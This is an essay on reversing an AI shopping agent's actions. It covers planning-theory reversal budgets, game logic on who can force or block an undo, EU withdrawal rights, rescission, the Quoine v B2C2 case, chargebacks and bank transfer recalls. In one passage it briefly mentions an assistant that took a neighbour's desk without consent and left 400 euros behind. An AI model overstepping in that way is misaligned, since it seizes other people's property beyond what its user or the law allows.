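best-case reversal cost = max over s′ of [min over ρ of cost(ρ)]

worst-case reversal cost = max over s′ of [max over ρ of cost(ρ)]

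Here s is a state in which the agent might take the action, s′ is a state the action might produce, and ρ is a route from s′ back to s that the policy allows. Both measures take the maximum over s′ (and over every s under consideration), so they cover the action's least convenient outcome. They differ in the later steps, which all turn out well in the best case and badly in the worst case. If the policy contains a loop, the worst case has no upper limit.

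An action is reversible within a budget k if some policy can undo it at a cost of at most k. The weak budget uses the policy's best-case cost, and the strong budget uses its worst-case cost. This distinction divides the actions that Med and colleagues had defined as strongly reversible into those with a finite strong budget and those for which every successful policy contains a loop.

The running example is a shopping agent. It can search for an item, add it to the cart, remove it, place the order, cancel an order that has not shipped and return one that has. Returning an item costs 10 and every other action costs 1. Adding an item may fail because the item becomes unavailable, and the agent then has to search again.

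Adding an item to the cart has a strong budget of 1. If the item is in the cart, the agent removes it, and if the attempt failed, the agent repeats the search. Either way, one step returns the agent to where it was before the attempt.

Placing the order is harder to undo, because the state to restore is the one with the item in the cart. Before shipping, the agent cancels, searches and adds the item again, at a cost of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. After shipping, it returns the item, searches and adds it again, at a cost of 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. The weak budget is therefore 12. No strong budget exists, because the item may become unavailable any number of times while the agent tries to put it back in the cart.

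This result makes the purchase look less reversible than it is, because it requires the undo to restore the exact earlier state, with the desk back in the cart. A user who regrets buying a desk wants the money back and doesn't care whether the desk is in the cart. If the undo ended when the order was cancelled or returned, it would need a budget of 1 before shipping and 10 after, so the strong budget would be a finite 10.

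A more important problem is that, in the example's graph, returning the item always works once the agent has paid the 10. The item can be out of stock, but the seller can't refuse the return.

### What the certificates establish

Canonaco and colleagues tested their method on 20 standard planning problems, with 1,871 actions in all. For each action, they looked for a single policy that undoes it in every state where the agent could take it.

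| Result | Actions |
|---|---|
| Weakly reversible, with a finite strong budget | 383 |
| Weakly reversible, with a strong-cyclic policy | 506 |
| Weakly reversible, with no strong policy found | 10 |
| Weakly reversible, with strong policies that did not combine into one | 1 |
| Irreversible | 158 |
| Unclassified | 813 |

The first four rows add up to 900 actions with a weak certificate, a proof that some way back exists from every outcome. Each action counts as 1 toward the budget, and the finite strong budgets never exceed 2, so the agent can undo the actions that have them in at most two actions. Of the 506 strong-cyclic actions, 504 come from one problem about air travel, so the total is little evidence of how common such actions are elsewhere.

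The unclassified group is large partly because the test is demanding. Of the 1,871 actions, 693 overwrite something without requiring it to have had a particular value beforehand, as when a file can be moved to the bin from any folder. Several earlier states then lead to the same result, so no single policy can be sure of restoring the right one. "Unclassified" means only that none of the tests gave an answer, and some of these actions may still be easy to undo for an agent that remembers where it started.

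The positive results are also limited because the method, to keep the search manageable, considers only undo steps that involve the variables in the original action's precondition. A budget found this way is an upper bound, since an undo that needs a smaller budget may exist outside the restricted search. An action that appears strong-cyclic may also have a loop-free undo outside the restricted search.

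A companion test identifies budgets that are too small to undo an action. It computes a lower bound on the cost of getting back and rejects any budget below that bound. With every action costing 1, it ruled out a budget of 1 for 788 of the 1,178 actions that the main method could handle. The test is useful even when other people are involved, because it requires no guess about them. If the cheapest carrier charges 60 euros to collect a desk and the buyer would have to pay it, the buyer can't return the desk for 40 euros, even if the seller agrees to take it back.

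The weak certificate is much less informative in such cases because it establishes only that an undo could happen. For a purchase, that means little more than that the seller might agree. The weak budget would be 12 whether sellers accepted 99 returns in a hundred or only one. Canonaco and colleagues leave out expected costs because their models contain no probabilities. They suggest that agents treat a small strong budget, but not a small weak one, as a sign that an action is safe to take without human approval.

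### Why a seller is not a slipping gripper

Letting the seller refuse returns does not repair the shopping graph. Suppose the seller can either accept a return request or refuse it, in which case the desk stays in the flat. The agent can keep asking until the seller accepts, and under the fairness assumption this policy is guaranteed to succeed. Placing the order is still strong-cyclic, and its weak budget is still 12, as it was when the seller could not refuse.

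Fairness is a sensible assumption for a robot whose gripper slips on one attempt in three. The attempts are independent, so the chance of ten slips in a row is about 1 in 59,000, and the chance of slipping forever is zero.

A seller who has already decided is different, because the reason for the first refusal, such as a shop rule against taking back assembled furniture, still applies to the second request. Each refusal is also evidence of such a rule. Suppose an assistant initially considers it equally likely that the seller decides each request afresh, accepting one in three, or that the seller has a fixed rule against returns. After five refusals the probability of a fixed rule is about 88 per cent, and after ten it is about 98 per cent. A planner that assumes fairness would treat the same ten refusals as bad luck.

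Even a seller who might say yes every time need not ever do so. Suppose the first request succeeds with probability 0.4, and each further request annoys the seller enough to halve the chance. Every request then has some chance of success, but the probability that none ever succeeds is

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × … ≈ 0.39

An assistant that kept asking forever would still fail about four times in ten. The error comes from drawing an arrow from "refused" back to "not yet asked". A more careful model would include the seller's mood in the state, so the assistant would never be in the same state twice and the fairness assumption would not apply.

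Whether retrying can help depends on whether the cause of the failure persists from one attempt to the next. It usually does when the failure is a person's decision, but it can with machines too. A gripper that slips because the object is greasy will keep slipping. Some human decisions also vary between attempts. A buyer who phones a large call centre may reach a different employee each time, each with some discretion, so at least the first few calls are roughly independent chances.

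Planners don't have to assume fairness for every action. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) lets the modeller specify which actions are fair, and make an action's fairness conditional on certain other actions occurring only finitely often. For the desk, the modeller could assume fairness for adding an item to the cart but not for asking for a refund. Asking repeatedly would then no longer count as a guaranteed undo, because the seller might refuse forever.

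This removes the false guarantee, which came from assuming fairness, that the seller must eventually agree. But without that assumption, no plan that depends on the seller is guaranteed, so a reliable shop gets the same result as a hostile one. The planner also still treats a refusal as an outcome of the agent's own action rather than as someone else's choice.

### Who can force the undo, and who can block it

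*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) provides a way to keep those choices separate. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) describes a game with several players. In each state, every player has one or more moves, and the players' moves together determine the next state. The central expression, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, is true if the players in group A have strategies that make φ true "no matter what other agents do" (*Cooperative Concurrent Games*, 2023). The sign ◇ means "eventually" and □ means "always".

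Alur and colleagues illustrate the logic with a train and a gate controller. The train can request entry to the gate, and the controller can grant, deny or delay the request. The train can't get through on its own, because the controller may deny or delay every request, but the two can get it through together. Once the controller has granted permission, the train can enter on its own and the controller can't stop it.

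A refund request has much the same structure. Let a be the agent, acting together with its user, let c be the counterpart, and let u mean that the action is undone. Three formulas cover the main possibilities:

⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇u: the agent alone can force the undo.

⟨⟨a, c⟩⟩◇u: the agent and the counterpart together can bring it about.

⟨⟨c⟩⟩□¬u: the counterpart alone can block it forever.

A reversal is unilateral exactly when ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇u is true. For the desk, u means that the user has the money back and the seller has the desk. In the table, the carrier is part of the seller's side.

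| Stage of the order | Agent alone can force the undo | Agent and seller together can | Seller alone can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the warehouse, with a working cancel button | yes | yes | no |
| On the lorry | no | yes | yes |
| Opened in the flat | no | yes | yes |
| Sold to the neighbour | no | no | yes |

The "yes" for the agent in the warehouse row holds only if the agent acts now. If it waits, the seller can load the lorry, and the agent can no longer force the undo. The "yes" also depends on treating the shop's software as part of the rules of the game. If the seller could override the cancel button and dispatch the desk anyway, that would count as a move for the seller, and the agent could not force the undo.

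In the last row, the agent and the seller cannot undo the purchase together because the neighbour has the desk. The formula becomes true for a group of three, ⟨⟨a, c, n⟩⟩◇u, where n is the neighbour. This suggests that the agent can identify its counterparts by finding the smallest groups that can bring about the undo and taking their other members. Checking one formula is quick, since the time grows only in proportion to the size of the game and the length of the formula. The number of possible groups doubles with each additional person, but few purchases involve more than a handful of people.

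When two players take turns, either the agent can force the undo or the counterpart can block it. With a third player, neither may be true. If the buyer's bank could also return the money, and the seller could not stop it, the agent could not force the undo alone, but the seller could not block it alone either. The agent would need help from either the seller or the bank, which is better than needing one of them in particular or needing both.

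In ATL, Alur and colleagues also attach each fairness constraint to a named player and to particular moves of that player. In a model of a message protocol, for example, they assume that the environment cannot send wrong acknowledgements forever. If we likewise include chance as a player, assume that it won't make the gripper slip forever, and make no such assumption about the seller, the agent can force a successful grip but not a refund.

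### What the logic leaves out

These formulas depend on what the players are able to do, not on whether the counterpart wants to help. Evaluating ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇u assumes that an opponent chooses every other player's moves to defeat the agent, while evaluating ⟨⟨a, c⟩⟩◇u assumes that the seller follows whatever joint plan works. Alur and colleagues call this a contrast between "adversarial possibility" and "collaborative possibility". Most actual sellers fall somewhere between these two assumptions.

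The formulas don't represent a duty to help either. A seller who is legally bound to refund the price can still refuse to pay, so ⟨⟨c⟩⟩□¬u holds for that seller just as it does for the neighbour who never owed anything. A modeller can account for the duty by adding a court as another player and asking what the agent and the court can achieve together. This is more accurate than deleting refusal from the seller's moves, which would treat an illegal act as physically impossible.

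Adding the players' interests to the game solves only part of the problem. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) extends the logic so that a group must both reach its goal and secure given levels of long-run average payoff. With payoffs for each member, one could ask whether the agent and the seller have a joint plan that undoes the sale and leaves the seller above some minimum, which would be useful to know before making an offer. But a long-run average is a poor measure of a single refund, because a one-off loss of 40 euros has no effect on an average over infinitely many steps. The guarantee must also hold whatever the players outside the group do, so the logic still includes no prediction of what they will choose.

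The agent must also know the game. Alur and colleagues show that when players see only part of the state, checking ATL formulas is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer every such question. An assistant rarely knows the shop's internal rules or how attached the neighbour is to the desk, but it can usually work out who would have to act, because that depends on who holds the desk and who holds the money. For the opened desk, that is the seller, however often the shop accepts returns.

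## Finding out who is obliged to undo the action

Once an assistant knows that only the seller can take back the opened desk, it needs to find out whether the seller is obliged to. This depends mostly on the law and the terms the buyer and seller agreed to, and it varies between countries.

### Powers, claims and liberties

In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations between people. He distinguished four, each pairing one person's position with a corresponding position held by another.

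| One person has | The other person has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a claim | a duty | The seller owes the user a refund. |
| a liberty (Hohfeld wrote "privilege") | no claim | The neighbour who bought the desk may keep it. |
| a power to change the legal position | a liability to that change | The user ends the contract by sending a notice. |
| an immunity | no power | The seller cannot raise the price after the sale. |

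If the agent's side has a claim to have an action undone, the counterpart owes the reversal. If the counterpart has a liberty to refuse, the reversal is discretionary. A power lets the agent's side change the legal position alone, but the reversal is unilateral only if nobody else has to act afterwards.

Cancelling a transaction often leaves somebody obliged to undo its effects. A consumer who withdraws from the online purchase of a desk ends the contract whether or not the seller agrees, but the seller still has the money. The consumer now has a claim to a refund, which the seller may fail to pay, and a duty to send the desk back. An order page that shows "cancelled" may therefore mean only that the contract has ended.

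The legal power to undo an action is also different from the practical ability to undo it. The operator of a trading platform can usually reverse a trade with a few database commands, but in one case from Singapore the operator was not entitled to do so.

### The right of withdrawal in the European Union

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, as amended (EUR-Lex, 2022), a consumer who buys from a business at a distance can withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the period runs from the day the consumer receives them, or receives the last item if the order arrives in several deliveries. For services and downloads, it runs from the day of the contract. The consumer only has to send notice of withdrawal before the period ends, but must be able to prove they sent it. If the seller never told the consumer about the right, the period lasts 12 months longer.

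Suppose the desk arrives on 1 March and the user withdraws on 15 March, the last possible day. The user must send the desk back by 29 March. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge by the same date, but may withhold the refund until the desk arrives or the user proves it is on its way. Even if both sides follow the law, the user may wait four weeks from delivery for the money.

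The user normally pays for return shipping. The user also pays for any loss of value caused by handling the desk more than necessary to find out what it is and whether it works. Screwing on two legs might be more handling than necessary, in which case the user gets less money back but keeps the right to withdraw.

The exclusions matter more, because they remove the right altogether. They include goods made to the buyer's specifications, such as a desk cut to fit an alcove, food that spoils quickly, hygiene products once unsealed, purchases at a public auction, and hotel rooms or hire cars for particular dates. Many of these would be hard to resell at the same price. A download is also excluded once it has begun, if the buyer expressly agreed to this and acknowledged losing the right. The right doesn't cover ordinary purchases in a shop or sales between neighbours either.

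The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) makes the withdrawal notice easier to send by requiring an online withdrawal function from 19 June 2026. Under the new Article 11a, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)204*, the seller's website or app must show a button labelled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear, throughout the withdrawal period. The consumer gives a name, identifies the contract, says where to send the confirmation, and presses a second button to confirm. The seller must then send an acknowledgement showing the content, date and time of the notice, which largely solves the problem of proof. The button does not speed up the refund. ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function* points out that consumers can still withdraw by form or e-mail.

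The same directive covers financial services bought at a distance. Consumers have 14 days to withdraw, or 30 for personal pensions, and the provider must return their money within 30 days. The right to withdraw does not cover shares, foreign exchange or other products whose price moves with the market, because buyers could otherwise wait to see which way the price went.

A directive requires member states to change their own law, so an assistant must also check the national law. Germany passed an act that was to take effect on the same day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Consumer Law*. Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* reported shortly before the deadline that Belgium had not yet changed its law. An assistant that finds no button should send an e-mail before the 14 days run out.

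### Rescission for misrepresentation or mistake

If no right of withdrawal applies, a contract generally binds a buyer who regrets it. The main exceptions concern how the contract was made. Rescission cancels a contract from the beginning, so each side gives back what it received.

In English law, a buyer who relied on the seller's false statement of fact, for example that a veneered desk is solid oak, can usually rescind the contract. The contract is voidable, meaning it stands until the buyer chooses to end it. The buyer can lose this power in four ways.

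- **Affirmation.** The buyer learns the truth and carries on with the contract, for example by keeping the desk and continuing to pay for it in instalments.
- **Delay.** In *Leaf v International Galleries* (1950), a buyer discovered after five years that a painting sold as a Constable was not one. The Court of Appeal held that it was too late to rescind, although the seller's statement had been false.
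- **An innocent third-party buyer.** Someone who pays for the goods in good faith, before the original owner rescinds, can keep them.
- **Impossibility of giving back.** A buyer who has sawn up the desk for shelves cannot return it, although courts accept some wear and adjust for it in money.

Under the third bar, the outcome can depend on how quickly someone acts. In *Car and Universal Finance v Caldwell* (1965), a man sold a car to a fraudster whose cheque bounced. He could not find the fraudster, so he told the police and a motoring association. The Court of Appeal held that this was enough to rescind the sale, and that the car was still his because he had done it before an innocent buyer acquired the car.

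Mistake is a narrower ground for undoing a contract. *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal decision, sets out two rules in Singapore law for cases in which only one side is mistaken. If the other side actually knew of a mistake about a fundamental term, the contract is void, meaning that it never existed. If the other side merely ought to have known, the contract is voidable only if that side also behaved unconscionably. This second rule comes from equity, a branch of law that softens the strict rules. English courts doubt that the second rule exists in English law.

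A mistake about the reasons for a contract is usually not enough to escape it. The judgment cites an English case from 2008 in which a company's employee settled a shipping claim for the wrong amount because he thought a ship had finished unloading on 13 October, when the true date was 24 October. The other side noticed the mistake and kept quiet, but the settlement still stood because the unloading date was not one of its terms. An assistant that orders a desk, wrongly believing it will fit the room, is in a similar position. Its position is worse if it accepts an obvious misprint in the price, because the seller may be able to escape the sale.

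### Agreement and release

Two parties who made a contract can also agree to end it, but neither is obliged to. In English law, if both still have something to do under the contract, their agreement to end it is binding because each gives up a claim against the other. If one has already performed, a promise to let the other off generally isn't binding unless it is in a formal deed or the other gives something in return. A seller who has delivered a desk and says "forget about the bill" might therefore still be able to claim the money, although a court may refuse if the buyer has relied on those words.

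An everyday promise can be released without formalities, but only by the promisee, the person who received it. Suppose someone promises a friend to help the friend's mother move house. The promise was made to the friend, so the mother cannot release the promisor by saying that she can manage, though this may well persuade the friend to do so. If the promisee has died, nobody can grant a release.

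A promisor who asks to be released needs to know who is answering. If a friend's scheduling software replies that help is no longer needed on Saturday, the promisor is released only if the friend authorised the software to decide such things. Silence does not release the promisor, and neither does a "yes" obtained by lying about being ill. In Hohfeld's terms, the promisee has both a claim to the help and the power to cancel that claim, and an agent that deceives the promisee interferes with that power.

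### Quoine v B2C2

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and made about 98 per cent of the exchange's market-making trades, which come from the standing offers that keep a market active. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but did not update the program that placed its own orders to match. The program could no longer get outside prices and stopped offering to trade ether for bitcoin. The list of open orders emptied over six days.

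On 19 April the exchange's software wrongly classed two customers who had borrowed ether as no longer able to cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its software needed a price to start its calculations, so Maxime Boonen, the director who had written most of it, had set a fallback of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when the market had too few orders. The going rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the going rate, for about 3,093 bitcoin.

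Quoine noticed the next day, cancelled the trades and moved the coins back. B2C2 sued. The Singapore High Court (2019) found that Quoine had broken its contract, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine argued that this bound only its customers, but the court held that it bound the exchange too. Quoine also cited a risk statement on its website, where it had written that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". It had posted the statement without telling customers that their terms were changing, so the statement had no contractual force. The court added that, even if binding, the statement would have covered only prices that differed from what a customer intended. The court also refused to read an unwritten power of reversal into a contract that expressly ruled one out. Quoine was technically able to undo the trades but had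 no legal power to, so B2C2 had a legal immunity against their reversal.

Quoine's main defence was mistake. It argued that the two customers would never have paid 250 times the market rate, and that B2C2 must have known this. But no human on either side knew about the trades until after they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

The majority considered what Boonen, the programmer, knew and intended, because B2C2's software was deterministic. It always produced the same output from the same input, so whatever it did followed from his choices. The majority asked whether, at any time from the programming to the moment of the contract, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken person would ever accept such a price, and whether he meant to exploit that. Because the period extends to the contract, someone who learns of an error and lets the program keep running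 to profit from it is not protected. The judges accepted that Boonen had mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect the firm in freak conditions. He had also twice lowered the fallback, from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10. B2C2 e-mailed Quoine about a "major" database breakdown the morning after the trades, but the contracts already existed, so what B2C2 knew by then was irrelevant.

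The majority also held that the customers' mistake was of the wrong kind, because their assumption that the exchange would work properly concerned the circumstances of the trades and not their terms.

One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a trader in Boonen's position would have thought on learning what had actually happened. The e-mail showed that B2C2 recognised a breakdown as soon as anyone looked. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. He would have made the contracts voidable rather than void, so that an innocent person who had since bought the bitcoin could keep it. Such buyers may have existed, because B2C2's software had already sold a little under a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades.

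Mance's test seems closer to what most people would consider fair, but it makes every automated trade less certain, because a court could reopen it based on what people thought the next morning. Under the majority's rule, even a glaring error can leave an agent in Singapore with no right to an undo if nobody foresaw or noticed the error before the contract was made.

### When an automated agent makes the mistake

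The *Quoine* decision covers deterministic programs. A shopping assistant built on a language model may answer the same request differently each time, and nobody can trace its choice of desk to a programmer's intention in the same way.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), from the United Nations body for trade law, covers both kinds of system. The UN General Assembly recommended it to all states in December 2024, but it has legal force only where a country enacts it. Under Article 7, an automated system's action counts as the action of whomever the parties agreed on or, if they made no agreement, of the person who uses the system to take that action. The user can't disown the action merely because the result was unexpected.

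Article 8, which countries may leave out, softens this. The other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. If an assistant orders 100 desks for a one-room flat, a shop that sees the address probably ought to suspect an error. If the assistant orders two desks instead of one, the user may be just as surprised, but the shop has no reason to suspect a mistake. This relief therefore works best for absurd mistakes, which are a minority.

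The parties can also agree to exclude Article 8, and an exchange can keep its own rules for reversing erroneous trades. UNCITRAL considered adding a general rule on how to determine a person's state of mind when a system acts for them, but left the question to judges. The Model Law therefore doesn't settle the disagreement between Mance and the majority.

In the United States, 49 states have enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood read section 10(2) as letting customers reverse a purchase if the shopping agent gave them no way to prevent or correct an error, and they note that no contract can remove this right. The section's wording is narrower. It covers an error that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and only if the individual gives prompt notice, returns what they received and has not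 benefited from it. It clearly helps a person who types 100 instead of 1 into a shop's automated system, but it is less clear that it helps against a shop when the person's own assistant made the error.

Stern and Greenwood also discuss the general American rule on one-sided mistakes, set out in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. A party can cancel a contract if it was mistaken about a basic assumption, the mistake has a material effect that harms it, and it doesn't bear the risk of the mistake. Either the other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. Their example is an assistant that books a trip to Paris, France, for a conference in Paris, Texas. They ask whether the hotel should have noticed the mistake if the booking note mentioned the Texas conference. Courts haven't settled this, or whether people who use such assistants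 accept the risk of the assistants' errors. An assistant that states the purpose of an order gives the other side a chance to notice a mistake and its user better evidence later.

According to Coyle's *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, a consumer in the United Kingdom who approves a payment with a PIN or fingerprint is ordinarily bound by it, even if an AI system filled the basket. The consumer may then have a claim against the company that provides the assistant. If that company presents an expensive upgrade as what the consumer asked for, it may be liable for misrepresentation. Coyle expects that the law will more often treat the error as poor service, for which the remedies are repair, repeat performance or a lower price. These often do little for a consumer who cannot return a costly purchase.

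Anyone with a right of withdrawal can avoid these arguments. An EU consumer whose assistant bought the wrong desk doesn't have to show what the seller knew, or even that there was a mistake. An assistant should therefore look first for a way to undo the action without giving a reason, and treat a claim based on mistake as a poor substitute.

### Whether a refusal blocks the undo or only sets a price

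Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), asked how the law protects an entitlement after deciding who holds it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone can take or destroy it without the holder's agreement by paying an amount set by a court or another public body. The holder of an inalienable entitlement cannot sell it even if willing. The American right to correct an error is similar in that no contract can remove it.

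A property rule protects the neighbour's ownership of the desk, so the neighbour can block the undo by refusing to sell. Suppose the desk would fetch 250 euros on the market but is worth 600 to the neighbour, who has arranged a study around it. The user must offer at least 600, and the neighbour may refuse even that. Under a liability rule, the user could take the desk for 250 euros and leave the neighbour 350 euros worse off. Calabresi and Melamed saw a case for liability rules where bargaining is too costly or one holder can demand an extortionate price, as when a government needs many plots of land for a park. That case does not extend to buying one desk from one neighbour. The assistant discussed earlier treated a property rule as a liability rule when it took the desk and left 400 euros in its place.

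The seller's position during the withdrawal period is closer to a liability rule. The seller's refusal has no legal effect, but the seller gets the desk back, along with compensation for any excessive wear. The law has already set what the buyer must pay to undo the sale. English law can also move a dispute towards a liability rule. If a misrepresentation was not fraudulent, the Misrepresentation Act 1967 allows a court to uphold the contract and award damages instead of rescission, so the buyer keeps the veneered desk and gets some money.

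B2C2 also ended up with a claim for damages. It had asked the High Court to order Quoine to carry out the trades, but the judge refused because bitcoin had risen so much in the meantime that the order would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. An assistant would learn a bad rule if it concluded that Quoine had been free to reverse the trades as long as it paid. The courts found that Quoine had breached the contract, and nobody knew at the time of the reversal how much it would have to pay.

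### Why a right may not produce a result

Enforcing a claim against a seller who ignores it takes money and time. Suppose pursuing the seller would cost the user 100 euros in unrecoverable fees and lost time, with an 80 per cent chance of getting paid. The claim is worth 0.8 × 400 − 100 = 220 euros for a 400-euro desk, but 0.8 × 60 − 100 = −52 euros for a 60-euro lamp. A sensible user would give up on the lamp, and a dishonest seller can count on that. The EU directive requires member states to provide effective enforcement and penalties, and a public authority or consumer organisation may be able to act where one buyer would not. A buyer who paid by card may also be able to dispute the charge without going to court.

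Insolvency can make a valid claim nearly worthless. In a withdrawal, the seller may wait for the desk, or for proof of posting, before paying. If the seller goes bankrupt after the user sends the desk but before the refund is paid, the user has neither the desk nor the money and must usually claim alongside the other creditors. B2C2 faced a similar risk. It argued that Quoine held its bitcoin on trust, which would generally have kept the coins away from Quoine's creditors. The Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because Quoine had warned customers that it could not return their assets if it went bankrupt. Without a trust, Quoine only owed B2C2 a debt, much as a bank owes its customer.

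Delay was the more obvious problem in that case. Quoine reversed the trades in a day. B2C2 sued within a month, on 18 May 2017, but the Court of Appeal didn't rule until 24 February 2020, almost three years after the trades. By then the courts had decided only that Quoine was liable, and still had to decide how much it should pay.

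## Getting money back: refunds, card disputes and transfer recalls

If a seller doesn't refund the 400 euros they owe for a returned desk, the buyer's options depend largely on how they paid. A seller can refund any payment. The buyer's bank can also take back a card payment through a dispute, or ask the receiving bank to return a bank transfer. Before paying, an assistant should know which of these procedures the payment method allows.

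### Asking the seller for a refund

The seller both decides on a refund and pays it. If the seller owes the refund, the law or the seller's terms set the deadline. Otherwise the seller can attach conditions. The buyer should keep proof of the order, the notice sent to the seller and the return postage. The seller loses the sale but gets the item back.

A seller that accepts cards has another reason to agree to a refund. Visa warns merchants in its guidelines that they can lose both the money and the goods in a disputed sale, and that responding to the dispute takes work. It advises them to issue a credit promptly when a cardholder contacts them directly with a valid dispute. Suppose the shop could resell the returned desk for 300 euros. A refund would then cost it 100 euros, while losing a dispute without getting the desk back would cost 400. Leaving fees aside, the refund is cheaper if the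 shop thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that the buyer will dispute the charge and win.

Large merchants also have to watch their total fraud reports and disputes. According to the payments company SeamlessChex, Visa classes a merchant in the United States, Canada or the EU as excessive if these number at least 1,500 a month and the merchant's ratio reaches 1.5 per cent. A merchant close to that limit may refund a doubtful claim just to stop it from being counted.

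A buyer can fairly tell the shop that they will dispute the charge if a refund it owes them doesn't arrive. Threatening to report a purchase they made as fraud is not permissible, so refunds people get that way should not raise the estimated probability that the shop will agree.

### Disputing a card payment

In a chargeback, the banks reverse a card payment whether or not the merchant agrees. It involves the cardholder, the issuer (the cardholder's bank), the merchant and the acquirer (the bank or processor that handles the merchant's card payments). On the Visa network, it works as follows.

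1. The cardholder complains to the issuer. The usual limit is 120 days, according to Chargebacks911's *Chargeback Rules Knowledge Guide*. US law guarantees credit card holders at least 60 days, as the payments company PaymentCloud notes.
2. The issuer decides whether the complaint fits one of Visa's dispute conditions, and may ask the cardholder for a detailed explanation. If it fits, the issuer sends the transaction back to the acquirer.
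3. The acquirer looks into the transaction. If the dispute is valid, it deducts the amount from the merchant's account and informs the merchant.
4. The merchant accepts the loss or contests it with documents. It has 30 days for each phase of the process. On the Mastercard network it has 45.
5. If neither side gives way, either can take the case to arbitration by Visa within 10 days. The fee for a ruling is $600, according to Chargeflow, a company that sells dispute software to merchants.

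Two contested phases and the wait for arbitration can therefore take 70 days, not counting the time the banks need. A dispute over one desk is unlikely to reach arbitration, because the fee exceeds the desk's price.

Visa groups its dispute conditions under four headings. Fraud covers purchases the cardholder denies making, and authorisation covers payments the merchant took without the issuer's approval. Processing errors include charging the wrong amount or charging twice. Consumer disputes include goods that never arrived, goods that don't match their description, and credits the merchant never processed. None of these conditions covers regret, so a user who keeps an accurately described desk past the return period has no honest ground for a chargeback. A user who withdrew in time and sent the desk back does have one if the merchant never refunded them.

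The chargeback therefore matters most for owed reversals, because it lets a buyer enforce the seller's duty without going to court.

The evidence a merchant needs to contest a dispute depends on the complaint. If the buyer claims that a refund never came, for example, the merchant can show the amount and date of the credit. A merchant without a good answer bears the loss, but the issuer bears certain fraud losses if the cardholder passed an identity check at checkout.

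If the merchant's account is empty, the acquirer must cover the loss. This makes a card much safer than a transfer when a seller goes bankrupt. In a notice about gift cards, Visa said that its general rule for insolvent merchants gave issuers 120 days to dispute a charge, counted from the last date the cardholder expected to receive the goods.

These rules still leave room for judgement. Patrick McKenzie, in *Finality does not exist in payments*, reports that entry-level employees of the issuer make almost all the decisions that matter in card disputes, and that similar cases end very differently at different banks. Issuers of premium cards side with their customers more often than mass-market banks do. Knowing which card the user holds therefore helps an assistant estimate the chance that a dispute will succeed.

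### How often card disputes succeed

Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35 per cent more than in 2019 (Visa, 2026). This figure does not show how many cardholders got their money back.

A percentage can be just as uninformative. American Express says on its *Disputes Education Center*, a site for merchants, that it can resolve 81.4 per cent of US cardholders' issues without involving the merchant. An issue can be resolved without a refund, as when a cardholder asks about a strange charge, sees the receipt and remembers the purchase, so this figure does not measure the chance of getting money back.

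Merchants' win rates can make cardholders' chances look worse than they are, because merchants don't contest every dispute. Suppose merchants accept 60 out of 100 disputes, contest the other 40 and win 16 of those. Cardholders keep the money in 84 cases, although the merchants' win rate of 40 per cent might suggest that cardholders succeed only 60 per cent of the time. A useful rate would count all the disputes that cardholders raised with their issuer, including those the issuer turned away, and would separate them by type of complaint, because a missing parcel is a very different case from a late change of mind.

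### Recalling a bank transfer

To recall a bank transfer, the payer asks their bank, which contacts the receiving bank. The receiving bank decides whether to return the money and may ask for the payee's consent first. The payee may already have moved the money, so asking quickly can matter more than meeting any formal deadline. If the recall fails, the payer bears the loss unless another rule shifts it.

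McKenzie describes how banks in the United States recall wire transfers, which they use for large payments. An employee at the sending bank calls a counterpart at the receiving bank and explains the mistake, and the two agree within minutes on what to do. They then sign a short "hold harmless" document, in which the sending bank promises to compensate the receiving bank if the recall later proves improper. Without this promise, the receiving bank would take a legal risk to correct someone else's error. International recalls are harder, since the two banks may have less reason to trust each other.

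McKenzie roughly guesses that American banks return about $4.5 billion this way every few days. Even if that is right, we can't calculate a success rate from it, because nobody has counted the requests that failed. Most of the money presumably belongs to banks and large companies whose staff deal with each other regularly, whereas a person who has mistyped an account number has no contact at the other bank to phone.

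The chance of recovering a transfer also depends on who received it and why. Suppose an assistant sends 400 euros to a stranger because it got one digit of the account number wrong. The stranger has given nothing in return and usually has a duty to pay it back. If the money instead went to the right seller for a desk the user no longer wants, the seller has a good reason to refuse. The two recall requests may look alike to the receiving bank, but the assistant should estimate that the first is much more likely to succeed.

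### What the FBI's figures count

The best-known recovery figures concern fraud. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes how the bureau tries to freeze stolen money. The victim must have been deceived into sending the money to an account in the United States, and must file an online complaint that includes the bank details. If the case meets the criteria of the FBI's Recovery Asset Team, the team asks a contact at the receiving bank to freeze the account. An assistant's honest mistake would not qualify, because nobody deceived the payer.

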